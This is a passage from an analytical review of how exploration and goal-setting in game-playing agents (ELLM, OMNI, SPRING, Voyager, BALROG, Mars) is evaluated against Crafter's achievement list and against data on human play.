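Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared agents directly with recordings of people instead of using an achievement list. They used the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and a Minecraft task in which players chop trees. Of the seven agents, one did nothing, one acted at random, and one was trained on the game's reward with the standard algorithm PPO. The other four were versions of two curious agents, RND and ICM, each trained both with and without the game's reward. All seven played the Atari games but only five played Minecraft, which made 26 pairings of an agent with a game.

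To measure the similarity between what an agent saw and what people saw, the researchers shrank each screen image to an 8-by-8 grey grid with four brightness levels. They then divided the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people had seen by the number that either had seen. If people saw 100 images and an agent saw 300, with 40 in common, the similarity would be 40/360, or about 0.11.

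They then correlated this similarity and the game's reward each with the three intrinsic quantities. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
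| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with similarity to human behavior than the game's reward did. Matusch and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants agents to behave like human players should prefer intrinsic objectives to task rewards. For achievement lists, this would suggest that a designer's score can be a poor guide to what people do in a game.

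But the similarity measure is crude, because it ignores actions, the order of events, and how long a player spent looking at anything. In Seaquest, the random agent was by this measure about twice as similar to people as PPO was, even though PPO earned about five times as much reward. Similarity was also very low, never exceeding 0.035 in any game, partly because the agents had 100 million frames of each Atari game and the people had only about 250,000. And an agent that has seen a wider variety of images has more chances to match one that a person saw, so some correlation between similarity and entropy would be expected whatever the agent was doing.

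The small number of agents is also a problem. The 26 pairings aren't independent, because the same few algorithms appear in every game. A single Atari game provides only seven points, and a correlation of 0.83 over seven points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.97. Matusch and colleagues offer the single-game figures only for exploratory analysis.

With so few data points, one unusual agent can produce most of a correlation, and the agent that did nothing came last on nearly everything. The next table gives the published correlation between entropy and human similarity in each Atari game, and the correlation recomputed from the published values without that agent.

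| Game | All seven agents | Without the do-nothing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation between entropy and resemblance to people comes almost entirely from the do-nothing agent, which, unlike people, never presses a button. Among the six agents that acted, entropy did not predict which ones resembled people. The correlation in Breakout depends much less on the do-nothing agent.

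Matusch and colleagues also didn't know what instructions the human players had received. If the players were trying to get a high score, their recordings are weak evidence of what people do without an assigned goal.

### Which discoveries people follow up

Little Alchemy 2, an online game that people play for fun, provides much better data on free play. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make up to 720 elements. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players, who together tried 4.7 million combinations. The average player found 51 elements, and nine players found all 720.

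The study defined empowerment more simply, as the number of further elements that an element can lead to. For example, a human, made from clay and life, leads to 83 new elements, such as love and ninja, while an alien, made from space and life, leads only to a UFO. Brändle and colleagues found that players favoured combinations likely to produce elements with many uses, and that this explained their choices better than a preference for elements they had rarely tried.

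The size of a player's inventory is in effect an achievement count with 720 items. Recent successful combinations made players slightly more likely to stop, which would be surprising if they cared only about raising this count. The researchers suspect that people like to stop after doing well. Players were more likely to continue if they had recently made elements with many uses. They clearly didn't treat all discoveries as equal, whereas a plain count does. Similarly, Hafner's experts often skipped the wood sword, which leads to nothing further.

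In a smaller experiment, 97 people played a version with ordinary names and pictures, and 98 played one with the same structure but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The preference for elements with many uses disappeared in the scrambled version. People apparently rely on what they already know about things like clay and life to guess what will be useful, which an agent that starts without such knowledge can't do. But these players earned money for new elements, so they played less freely than the online players.

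Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that one person designed the game's combinations, so players may have followed his intuitions about what each combination should produce. They reply that other people shared these intuitions in a validation study, and that games must fit people's intuitions to be playable. Both points are reasonable, but they apply better to a game that millions have downloaded than to a benchmark that few people play for fun.

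Adults may not represent everyone, either. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, which compares adults and children in Little Alchemy, cites earlier research in which children were more likely than adults to seek uncertainty. Similarly, the children in the Crafter study matched the adults on only one of the three quantities measured, information gain.

### Goals people invent

In Crafter and Little Alchemy, researchers have to infer goals from behaviour. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people for their goals directly. Participants explored a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and made up a game to play in it. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room, and have a scoring system.

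After dropping games that broke these rules, were unclear or were too complicated, the researchers had 98. They translated each by hand into a small program that could calculate the score from someone's play. This let them break the games into structures, such as "the player holds an object", and count how often each one occurred. They found 126 structures, 63 of which appeared only once. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three combine into the simple game of throwing a ball into a bin.

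A short list of achievements could therefore cover much of what these people wanted to do, but it would miss many unusual ideas. One participant wanted the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. An achievement called "block on desk" would record the result but not the restrictions, which are what make the game challenging.

These goals aren't a random sample of what people care about. Davidson and colleagues concede that not all goals are equivalent to games, and say that "I want to do well in school" would be hard to write as a program. They asked for games with scores, so they selected goals that code can check, which is the same bias that achievement lists have. Even so, half of the structures were unique.

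People also differ in which goals they choose from a fixed menu. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 175 people played an alchemy game with six potions and freely chose which one to try to brew in each of 144 rounds. They gradually explored and learned recipes, and varied a lot in how they did so, though nobody paid them extra for learning or told them about the test at the end. Five language models given a text version mostly either stuck with the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act as the student participants, helped only a little. So researchers can't rely on a language model of this kind to predict which goals people would choose, and one list of goals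 can't describe everyone equally well.

Researchers can also watch first and write the list afterwards. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen language-model agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. A starting file described the agents as curious and easily bored but gave them no task. The researchers watched replays, worked out categories of activity, then had a language model label the recordings. Most agents climbed the island's raised platforms, but one never did and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures such as a butterfly and a sailboat. A list written in advance around climbing would have ranked that agent last. The agents' starting file and their training on human writing make them poor evidence of what an agent would do without human influence, but the method would work for other agents.

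### Acting like people and serving them

One objection to all these comparisons is that resembling human behaviour isn't the same as serving what people value. Players get lost, walk into zombies and press the wrong button, and an agent that copied these mistakes would be more human-like but no more useful. People also fail to do things they want to do. Hafner's experts rarely found diamonds, so an agent that found them easily would look less human, even though the experts would have liked to do the same.

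The objection is right, especially about the image-overlap measure, which scores a blunder as highly as a success. It applies less to choices people make without pay or instructions. If thousands of players follow up the human and ignore the alien, or a child says "I need meat!" and goes looking for a cow, that is fairly good evidence of what they find worth doing in that game, though not of what matters to them in life.

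This evidence is useful mainly because it comes from people who didn't write the achievement list. If Hafner both picked the achievements and judged them to be meaningful, his judgment would add little support. Players with no assigned goal who had never seen the list could choose to do other things, so it would be stronger evidence if they kept choosing the listed achievements.

The existing studies are only partly independent in this way. The Crafter players chose freely, but the researchers scored them on Hafner's list, and the buttons revealed part of that list to the players. Matusch and colleagues computed similarity without any list, but couldn't tell whether the people were playing freely. The participants in the bedroom invented their own goals, but the researchers didn't score any agents against those goals. A better test would have people play Crafter freely and say what they were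 trying to do, then watch recordings of agents and say which accomplishments they would have wanted for themselves. Researchers could then check whether people preferred the agents with higher achievement counts.

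## ELLM: goals suggested by a language model

A curious agent without the everyday knowledge that the Little Alchemy players relied on may spend its time on novelties no person would bother with, such as every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried to use a language model to supply this knowledge. Their method, ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs"), asks the model what a player might sensibly do next and rewards the agent for doing it.

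If this works, the agent's goals should resemble human goals from the start, and a high achievement count would be easier to interpret. Du and colleagues both reported the count and audited the goals, so ELLM is an unusually good case for checking how far the count agrees with the audit.

### From a description to a reward

The language model, OpenAI's Codex, suggests goals based on a text description of the game, without access to the screen or control of the agent. A captioner, in this case a hand-written program that reads the game's internal state, lists what is in view, what the agent is carrying and conditions such as hunger. The prompt combines this description with the available verbs, two examples of good answers and the question "What do you do?" Codex then outputs suggestions such as "chop tree".

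After the agent acts, another captioner describes what it did. A smaller language model converts this caption, *c*, and each suggestion, *g*, into lists of numbers, E(*c*) and E(*g*), that reflect their meaning. ELLM measures how similar they are by the cosine of the angle between them:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

If there are *k* suggestions, the reward is

r = max Δ(c, g_i) over i = 1, …, k, if this maximum is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

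Suppose the agent can see a tree, a cow and some water, and the model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water". The agent chops the tree, and the captioner produces "chop tree". This matches a suggestion exactly, so the similarity is 1 and the agent earns a reward of 1. If it had chopped grass instead, the caption "chop grass" might have had a similarity of 0.7 to "chop tree". With a threshold of 0.9 the agent would earn nothing, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would earn 0.7 for something nobody suggested. (The similarity of 0.7 and the two thresholds are only for illustration.)

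ELLM also removes any suggestion the agent has already carried out in the same episode. Without this rule, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else. The rule makes the reward much like an achievement count, since both give credit only the first time something happens in an episode.

Some of the agents received the language model's suggestions as an input, and others received only the reward. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between them during exploration. Yet an agent that never receives the suggestions has no goals in the sense used by Colas and colleagues' survey, because its policy has no input that specifies what to aim for. It has only learned which actions tend to bring reward in which situations. Agents with and without goals of their own can therefore unlock about the same number of achievements.

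### The count, in a modified Crafter

Du and colleagues thought that Crafter's all-purpose "interact" action gave agents too much help, so they replaced it with specific combinations of a verb and a noun. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical ones, such as drinking a tree or eating a zombie. To make learning easier for every method, they also strengthened the agent's attacks and reduced the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one.

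In this version of the game, ELLM agents unlocked about six achievements per episode, averaged over five training runs. Agents with the true reward, which came from exact checks on a list of valid goals, unlocked about nine. The curiosity-driven agents RND and APT unlocked fewer than three, as did an agent that earned reward for any new verb-noun combination, including nonsensical ones.

Twice as many achievements is a big improvement, and ELLM made it without access to the achievement list. But the 260 actions probably hurt the curious agents more than they hurt ELLM. In the original game, an agent that presses "interact" in front of a tree gets wood. In the modified game, it has to find "chop tree" among many useless alternatives, and a language model is very good at ruling out "drink tree". Du and colleagues acknowledge that ELLM helps less where there is little room for such guidance.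 They did test the game without the other two changes, the stronger attacks and the table that needs less material, and the methods kept the same order, though with only three runs each.

### What the agents earned reward for

Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions into four groups. Good suggestions, such as chopping a tree, made sense and were possible at the time. Some did not fit the context, such as making a table without any wood. Others lacked common sense, such as mining grass or attacking a plant. The rest were impossible under Crafter's rules. The researchers then sorted the goals that earned the agent a reward the same way, and repeated the analysis with a prompt that contained two example goals instead of seven.

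| | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, two-goal prompt | Rewarded, two-goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Lacked common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Ignored the context | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the main prompt, nearly a third of the rewarded goals lacked common sense, twice their share of the suggestions. Impossible suggestions never earn a reward and ill-timed ones rarely do, which raises the share of the other groups. But that alone would bring the share of senseless goals to only about 20% (16.4 out of 81.3), so the agent must have completed them more readily than the good ones, probably because they are easier. ELLM treats an action as successful if the agent attempts it in front of the right object, so the agent can complete "mine grass" by trying it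 in front of some grass, while making a sword requires wood and a table.

The achievement count can't show any of this, because Crafter has no achievement for mining grass and subtracts nothing for wasted effort. If one agent chops a tree, drinks and places a plant, and another does the same but also mines grass and attacks a plant, both have the same achievement count. Yet the first has earned three rewards, all for sensible goals, while the second has earned five, including two for nonsensical ones.

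With the two-goal prompt, the share of good suggestions fell by almost half, and most of the rewarded goals now lacked common sense. Yet Du and colleagues report that the agent maintained its performance during exploration. An agent needs to be given the goal "chop tree" only some of the time to learn to chop trees, and the score doesn't reflect the nonsense it does in between. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it shows fairly directly that the quality of an agent's goals can change a lot while its achievement count stays about the same.

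The experiment also helps with the worry that the researchers had revealed part of the list in the prompt. The seven example goals in the main prompt were eating a plant, chopping a tree, attacking a skeleton, drinking water, chopping grass, attacking a cow and placing a plant. Each corresponds closely to one of Crafter's 22 achievements (chopping grass is how a player gets a sapling). By Du and colleagues' count, these examples supplied six of the ten different good actions for which the agent earned reward. An agent that learned only what was in the examples could have reached a count of about six. But the count stayed about as high when the prompt contained only two example goals, so the examples probably don't explain most of it. The two-example prompt did tell the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft, which is a different kind of hint.

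The researchers devised the audit's categories themselves, and they counted a goal as "good" if it made sense in the game, which is a much lower bar than being something players want to do. The percentages also describe only one old language model with particular prompts. Smaller models gave worse results in early experiments, and current models might suggest far less nonsense. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out, because the achievement count doesn't measure the quality of the suggestions.

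### A missing pickaxe and an impossible house

A fixed list can also expose a problem that an audit of the suggestions would miss. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so even if all its suggestions were sensible, the agent had no reward for learning one of the most important skills in the game. Without a wood pickaxe, the agent can't complete 11 of the 22 achievements, including making the pickaxe itself. The list shows success rates at or near zero for these achievements, so a researcher can see where to look for the problem.

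So the list is useful partly because it doesn't depend on the language model. If Du and colleagues had scored the agent only on the goals that Codex suggested, the missing pickaxe would not have lowered its score. They propose several remedies, such as adding a curiosity reward, giving the model a record of what the agent has already achieved, or putting facts about the game into the prompt.

"Build a house" is the reverse case. Codex suggested it, and many Minecraft players would think it worth doing, but the audit classified it as impossible because Crafter has no such action. The audit put 5% of suggestions in that group, and most of them were otherwise sensible. Hafner's long-trained agent enclosed itself in stone shelters at night, which is about as close to a house as Crafter allows. But ELLM's captioner describes single actions, so it would have reported only that the agent placed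 a stone, and neither the reward nor the achievement list could have registered the shelter as a house.

### When the caption is wrong

The hand-written captioner has access to the game's internal state, which real-world agents wouldn't have. Du and colleagues therefore also trained a captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. It produced full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood". Because the wording varied more, the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

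The reward missed 11% of real accomplishments on average. It missed chopping grass every time, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity measure didn't match that description to the suggestion "chop grass". False rewards were a bigger problem. An agent that chopped a tree would very probably earn the reward for chopping grass too, and similar mistakes were common when two achievements shared a word like "wood" or "collect".

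In three runs with this captioner, ELLM's achievement count fell but remained fairly good. The count was still accurate because the game's own code detected the achievements, but the agent's reward was not, so the agent could have been rewarded for a goal it had not reached. A researcher who relied on the agent's record of its goals would be misled, and would need the game's hard-coded checks to notice.

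### Seven assigned tasks

Du and colleagues used seven tasks to test whether agents had learned anything useful after a period of exploration. Four were close to items on the achievement list: placing a table, attacking a cow, making a wood sword and mining stone. The other three were chopping four trees in a row, collecting water and then chopping grass, and planting two plants in a row.

Continuing to train the exploring agents on the new tasks worked badly. Rewards were much rarer, and the agents often unlearned what they knew, including how to move around. The researchers instead trained a new agent for each task and let the old agent guide it. When the new agent would normally have tried a random action, it took the old agent's choice half the time.

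The ELLM agents that took goals as an input did best on average, and ELLM was the only method that made some progress on all seven tasks. Results varied a lot between tasks and between runs. ELLM agents had usually learned to place tables and attack cows while exploring, so they did well on those tasks. They hadn't usually learned to make wood swords, so their success on that task depended on how soon they happened to find the solution. Mining stone was so hard that every method failed until the researchers added rewards for the intermediate steps.

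This is better evidence of useful skills than the count alone. The three tasks that aren't on the list are especially informative, because ELLM's rule against repetition had discouraged agents from chopping several trees in one episode. However, the goal-conditioned agents also received the sequence of subgoals for each task, so some of their advantage came from being told what to do. The researchers also chose the tasks themselves, and nobody asked players whether they value results such as a row of two plants. The tests show that ELLM's exploration prepares an agent for some tasks a person might give it, which is a reasonable aim for exploration, but they don't show whether the agent's own goals were any good.

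### Housekeep: correct answers from a crowd

Du and colleagues' other test used a standard from outside their team. In *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a simulated robot has to tidy a house without being told where each object belongs. The correct placements came from 372 people on Amazon's crowd-work site. Each participant saw an object and a room, and sorted the room's surfaces into those where the object would be in a tidy house, those where it would be in an untidy one, and those where it was unlikely to be at all. Ten people judged each object-room pair.

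A placement counts as correct if more than half of the annotators consider it correct. A robot that puts a vase on a certain shelf succeeds if six out of ten people would keep it there, but fails if only five would. This cutoff hides much of the disagreement between annotators. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. After they kept only the eight most consistent annotations out of every ten, about 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement. Agreement was lower for fruit, medicines and packaged food, because people keep these in different places. One of their scores sensibly gives partial credit based on the share of annotators who approve of a placement.

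ELLM used a small part of Housekeep: four rooms with five misplaced objects each. A version of GPT-3 answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place, and the agent earned reward for picking up and placing objects according to those answers. This table compares the model's answers with the crowd's.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements the model accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
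| Wrong placements the model rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

Each object has only a few correct places, so a single answer can change the percentages in the top row a lot (85.7% is what six out of seven would give). Some of the model's mistakes also look like differences of opinion. It suggested putting a vase on the living-room table, which the crowd's answers didn't allow, and rejected putting a pan in the living-room cabinet, which they did allow. Many people would agree with the model on both. Du and colleagues suggest that the answers are ambiguous because the annotators disagreed.

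In three of the four Housekeep tasks, ELLM agents put more objects in the right places than the curious agents did, even before they were trained on the correct answers. The advantage was greatest in the first two tasks, where the model agreed best with the crowd. In Crafter, the suggestions got much worse with the two-goal prompt, but the achievement count barely changed. The difference is probably because Housekeep's score directly measures what the goals specify, which is where objects go. If the model suggests putting the vase in the sink, the agent learns to put it there and loses a point. Four tasks are too few to establish a trend, but this kind of score is better suited to judging whether an agent's goals match people's preferences.

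The crowd's judgments still cover only a narrow set of preferences, about where objects such as a vase belong. The designers decided that the robot should tidy, which surfaces counted as possible places, and which objects to include.

### OMNI and the meaning of "interesting"

ELLM uses a language model to suggest sensible goals. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to identify interesting goals. The theory is that people write a lot about what they find interesting and boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned to tell the difference.

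OMNI starts with a set of tasks and gives the agent more practice on those where its success rate is changing fastest. It first corrects each rate for luck, using (t − b)/(1 − b), where t is the agent's success rate and b is the rate for random play. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and random play 50%, the corrected rate is 0.2. A language model then labels tasks as interesting or boring, given what the agent can already do, and OMNI multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001.

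Zhang and colleagues chose which tasks counted as interesting in the Crafter experiments. They removed the survival part of the game and labelled the 15 achievements unrelated to survival as interesting. They then added 90 "boring" tasks, which repeated the interesting ones in larger numbers, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The next table shows what agents learned, counting a task as learned if they succeeded at least 20% of the time.

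| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's labels (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI is clearly a good way to choose practice tasks in this setting, since it did better even on the full set, boring tasks included. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that language models can capture key aspects of what people find interesting, because OMNI did about as well as an "oracle" that labelled the tasks perfectly. But the oracle was the researchers' own list of 15, and they had also put their rule into the prompt. Three examples there label a task boring if it only changes the number in something the player can already do, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood when the player can collect one. GPT-3 learned to apply that rule, which is weak evidence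 about what people in general find interesting.

In another experiment, they replaced GPT-3 with a program that grouped task descriptions by similarity and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. It performed as well as GPT-3 on the main test, so the test didn't require any knowledge of human interests. GPT-3 did better when the boring tasks also included combinations, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, because the simpler program treated these as new.

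In the most revealing test, GPT-3 labelled "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood", and most people would surely agree. But the agent didn't understand English and had to learn each phrase separately, so skipping synonyms, which the oracle counted as interesting, lowered its score. After Zhang and colleagues explained this limitation in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answers and the agent caught up with the oracle. The fix was sensible for a training method, but it changed the meaning of "interesting" to "useful for this agent to practise", which made the answer most people would give wrong.

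Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once an agent is trained to satisfy it, and they propose correcting it with regular human feedback. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a later version, generates new tasks as it runs. A language model compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and judges whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. This should reduce repetition, but it uses one model's judgement to check another's.

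### Later tests and successors

Molinaro and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that nobody had validated the assumption behind methods like OMNI by directly comparing the goals people and language models choose. In their potion game, three of the five models chose easy potions more often than people did, and several tended to pick whichever potion came first on the menu, which people didn't do. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human averages, but its choices were less varied. This isn't quite a test of OMNI, because a model that doesn't choose like a person might still be good at recognizing what people find interesting.

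*A Matter of Interest* (2025) is closer to that question. It compares people's and language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are. The models that agreed best with people on human-written problems did not reliably agree best on problems written by language models. If the same is true of games, we couldn't use a familiar list like Crafter's achievements to check how well a model judges the new goals it comes up with, which are the ones that matter for a self-directed agent.

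Crafter's list is still the usual test. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* uses a language model's goals to guide exploration and measures the result with the 22 achievements. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) uses the same 22 to produce two scores. The first is the share of achievements that an agent unlocks in an episode without instructions. The second is the number it has learned to complete when a written instruction names the goal and its prerequisites. The second score is better evidence of control, since an agent that unlocks achievements by accident would do badly on it.

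*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a custom set of goals that goes beyond the achievements of Craftax, Crafter's larger successor. The agent pursues one goal per episode and earns a reward only for reaching it, not for anything else it unlocks on the way, so the researchers can tell whether it achieved the intended goal. The prompt also tells the language model not to assume that the agent can reason in language or knows the game's rules. GPT-3 made a similar mistaken assumption about gathering wood.

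## Agents that already know the game: SPRING, Voyager and altered rules

In ELLM, a language model suggested goals, but a separate agent had to learn how to reach them from scratch. Researchers soon began letting language models play the games themselves. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text, including wikis and players' guides for popular games like Minecraft. A model that makes a pickaxe may therefore be recalling instructions from that text, which curious agents like RND could not do.

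If so, the achievement count is poor evidence that the agent discovered anything. But people wrote the guides, so an agent that gets its goals from them might have goals closer to people's own than an agent that starts exploring with no prior knowledge. The effect of recall therefore has to be assessed separately for discovery and for how human the goals are.

### SPRING: reading the paper first

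In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Crafter with notes from Hafner's paper, which introduced the game. A language model checked each paragraph of the paper and kept those it classified as useful for playing. It then extracted the game's objectives, the available actions and the requirements for each, and combined them into the notes.

At every step, GPT-4 received this digest and a text description of the last two screens. It then answered nine questions in a fixed order, including which three sub-tasks to pursue and whether it met the requirements for each action. The last answer was the action to take.

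SPRING scored 27.3% over five games, with no training in Crafter. DreamerV3, the best reinforcement learning agent in the comparison, scored 14.5%, and Hafner's experts scored 50.5%. SPRING's lead over DreamerV3 in reward was much smaller (12.3 to 11.7), because the Crafter score gives so much weight to rare achievements. As with the experts' score, the comparison is a little unfair to the trained agents, because their success rates include their early episodes.

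SPRING never received the game's reward, but the digest in its prompt included the objectives, which were close to the achievement list. Its score shows that GPT-4 could follow written advice over hundreds of steps, but not which goals GPT-4 would have chosen without that advice.

Wu and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data could not have covered Crafter, because it ended in September 2021, before the game's release. Hafner's paper dates from the same month, so the margin is small. Wu and colleagues also tested the agent without the digest, and its reward fell to 0.5, below the 2.1 that random play earns.

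The digest also gave GPT-4 its list of valid actions, so this result doesn't prove that the agent's knowledge of the game came from the paper. When the program couldn't match GPT-4's answer to an action, it used the default action, "do". Without the digest, GPT-4 may have had enough knowledge of Minecraft to identify the need for wood and a table, but not to give commands the program would accept.

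Two other variants are more informative. When the digest contained only the actions and their requirements, the agent earned a reward of 8.2, two-thirds of what it earned with the full digest. When it contained everything except the rule that making a wood pickaxe requires a nearby table, the agent earned 9.4. It failed several times to make the pickaxe before identifying the missing requirement. The researchers credit this to trial and error, but Minecraft has the same rule, so GPT-4 might have remembered it.

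The agent still had to find out some things by playing. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, reuses the digest and notes that it omits how much wood a table needs and how much stone a furnace needs. SPRING could keep gathering materials until building worked, but it saw only the last two screens, so it could hardly remember the amounts.

The text also seems to have influenced what SPRING didn't do. It never placed a stone, which takes a single action once the player has one. Wu and colleagues say this is because Hafner's paper doesn't discuss placing stones as beneficial. But the paper describes an agent that blocked arrows and closed caves with stones, so either the digest left this out or GPT-4 didn't use it.

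Having the right information doesn't guarantee good play, either. *AgentKit* (2024) ran SPRING with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper model, and SPRING did much worse than with GPT-4. AgentKit's own agent earned about as much reward as the original SPRING and 80% more than SPRING with GPT-4-turbo. The researchers suspect that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning and more likely to get stuck.

### Voyager: an agent that proposes its own tasks

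In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 much more control over its goals. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 reads a description of the agent's situation and its completed and failed tasks, then proposes the next task, such as crafting a stone shovel. It writes code for the task using ready-made commands for mining, crafting and fighting. If the code fails, GPT-4 revises it up to four times. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded, and if it did, Voyager saves the program in a skill library.

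Voyager is close to an autotelic agent as Colas and colleagues' survey defines the term. The written task is the goal description, and the second copy of GPT-4 is the goal-achievement function. Researchers can also read the proposed tasks, so they don't have to guess what the agent was pursuing when it obtained an item.

However, the prompt steered GPT-4 considerably. It named the game and set the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible and becoming the world's best Minecraft player. It included instructions to propose novel and interesting tasks, look for rare resources and make equipment from better materials. For the first few tasks, it showed only selected parts of the inventory, such as logs, planks, coal and pickaxes, a strong hint about where to start.

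The prompt also ruled out building, placing, planting and trading, because the success check couldn't see the screen to confirm the results. It barred GPT-4 from proposing a shelter, even at night, because the agent was supposed to keep exploring. These rules excluded much of what people enjoy in Minecraft, and most of the remaining tasks were ways to obtain items, which the main score counts. Voyager could build a house when people checked its work or broke the job into steps, so the restriction came largely from the success check.

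Wang and colleagues openly relied on the models' existing knowledge of Minecraft. Once the agent had completed fifteen tasks, GPT-3.5 began generating questions and answers about the game to help GPT-4 choose the next task. The researchers could supply pages from a Minecraft wiki, but considered them optional because GPT-3.5 already had a good understanding of the game.

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. When the researchers replaced its proposed tasks with a random sequence, the number of items fell by 93%, because many tasks are too hard if attempted too early. GPT-4 was clearly good at ordering tasks sensibly, but guides to Minecraft explain that order too. GPT-4 sometimes proposed a "copper sword", which the game didn't have. The agent can't have encountered one while exploring, so GPT-4 seems to have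 extended a familiar pattern.

The researchers describe Voyager as making novel discoveries. The items it obtained were new to its inventory, but nearly all of them were probably described in GPT-4's training data. One of the researchers' tests shows roughly how much the exploration added. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass, with three attempts at each.

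Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the skill library it had built while exploring, and in 11 without it. The saved programs helped, reducing the average number of rounds from about 30 to 19, but GPT-4 evidently knew how to make a compass or could quickly work it out.

### BALROG: the list as an instruction

In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested language models on six games, including Crafter. The Crafter prompt listed all 22 achievements, told the model to complete them, and described each action along with the materials and equipment it required. The models received text descriptions of the game, and in a second test some also received an image.

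These results date from November 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. With text alone, GPT-4o did best, unlocking an average of 33.1% of the achievements over ten games, or about seven per game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet unlocked 32.7%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, unlocked 12.7%, or about three per game, compared with 2.3 for a random agent in Hafner's tests. With images, the best result was 37.3%. It is listed under Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one table, but according to the text, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first.

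BALROG's 33.1% is the average share of achievements unlocked, while SPRING's 27.3% is a Crafter score, so the two can't be compared directly. SPRING's reward of 12.3 implies that it unlocked 12 or 13 achievements per game, since changes in health can lower the total by at most 0.9. On BALROG's measure, SPRING would score more than 55%. The digest may not explain the whole difference, because SPRING also used a different model and asked it nine questions at every step.

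Paglieri and colleagues say that simple memorization is of little help in BALROG because each episode takes place in a newly generated world. A model can't memorize the map, but the rules stay the same, so a model that remembers how to make a pickaxe can use that knowledge in every world.

Still, the models often failed to use what they knew. In NetHack, a much harder dungeon game, they frequently died from eating rotten food, although they identified it as dangerous when asked. In Crafter, unlike Hafner's long-trained agent, they didn't learn to build shelters against monsters at night. Most models did somewhat worse when Crafter was given three-dimensional graphics to make it look more like Minecraft. A low achievement count therefore doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of the game.

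Researchers continue to test language models on Crafter. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses BALROG's version of the game, and Epoch AI's *BALROG* page republishes results from the benchmark's official leaderboard. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists SPRING's score of 27.3% among the baselines for a system in which a language model plans and a reinforcement learning agent acts.

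### Changing the rules

Changing the game's rules while keeping its achievements is one way to separate recall from learning. An agent that learns from the game should adapt, while one that relies on what it has read will make mistakes.

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes Crafter in three ways. Terrain changes affect where things are found and what happens when the player walks on them, so trees might grow near sand and lava might be safe. Survival changes affect creatures and food, so cows might attack. Dependency changes affect what the player gets from each material and what each tool or object requires. In one world, mining stone produces diamonds, and a table requires two of them.

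To keep every achievement possible, the researchers ruled out deadlocks, such as needing a wood pickaxe to get wood, and made sure each world contained enough materials. They then picked seven altered worlds and compared them with ordinary Crafter.

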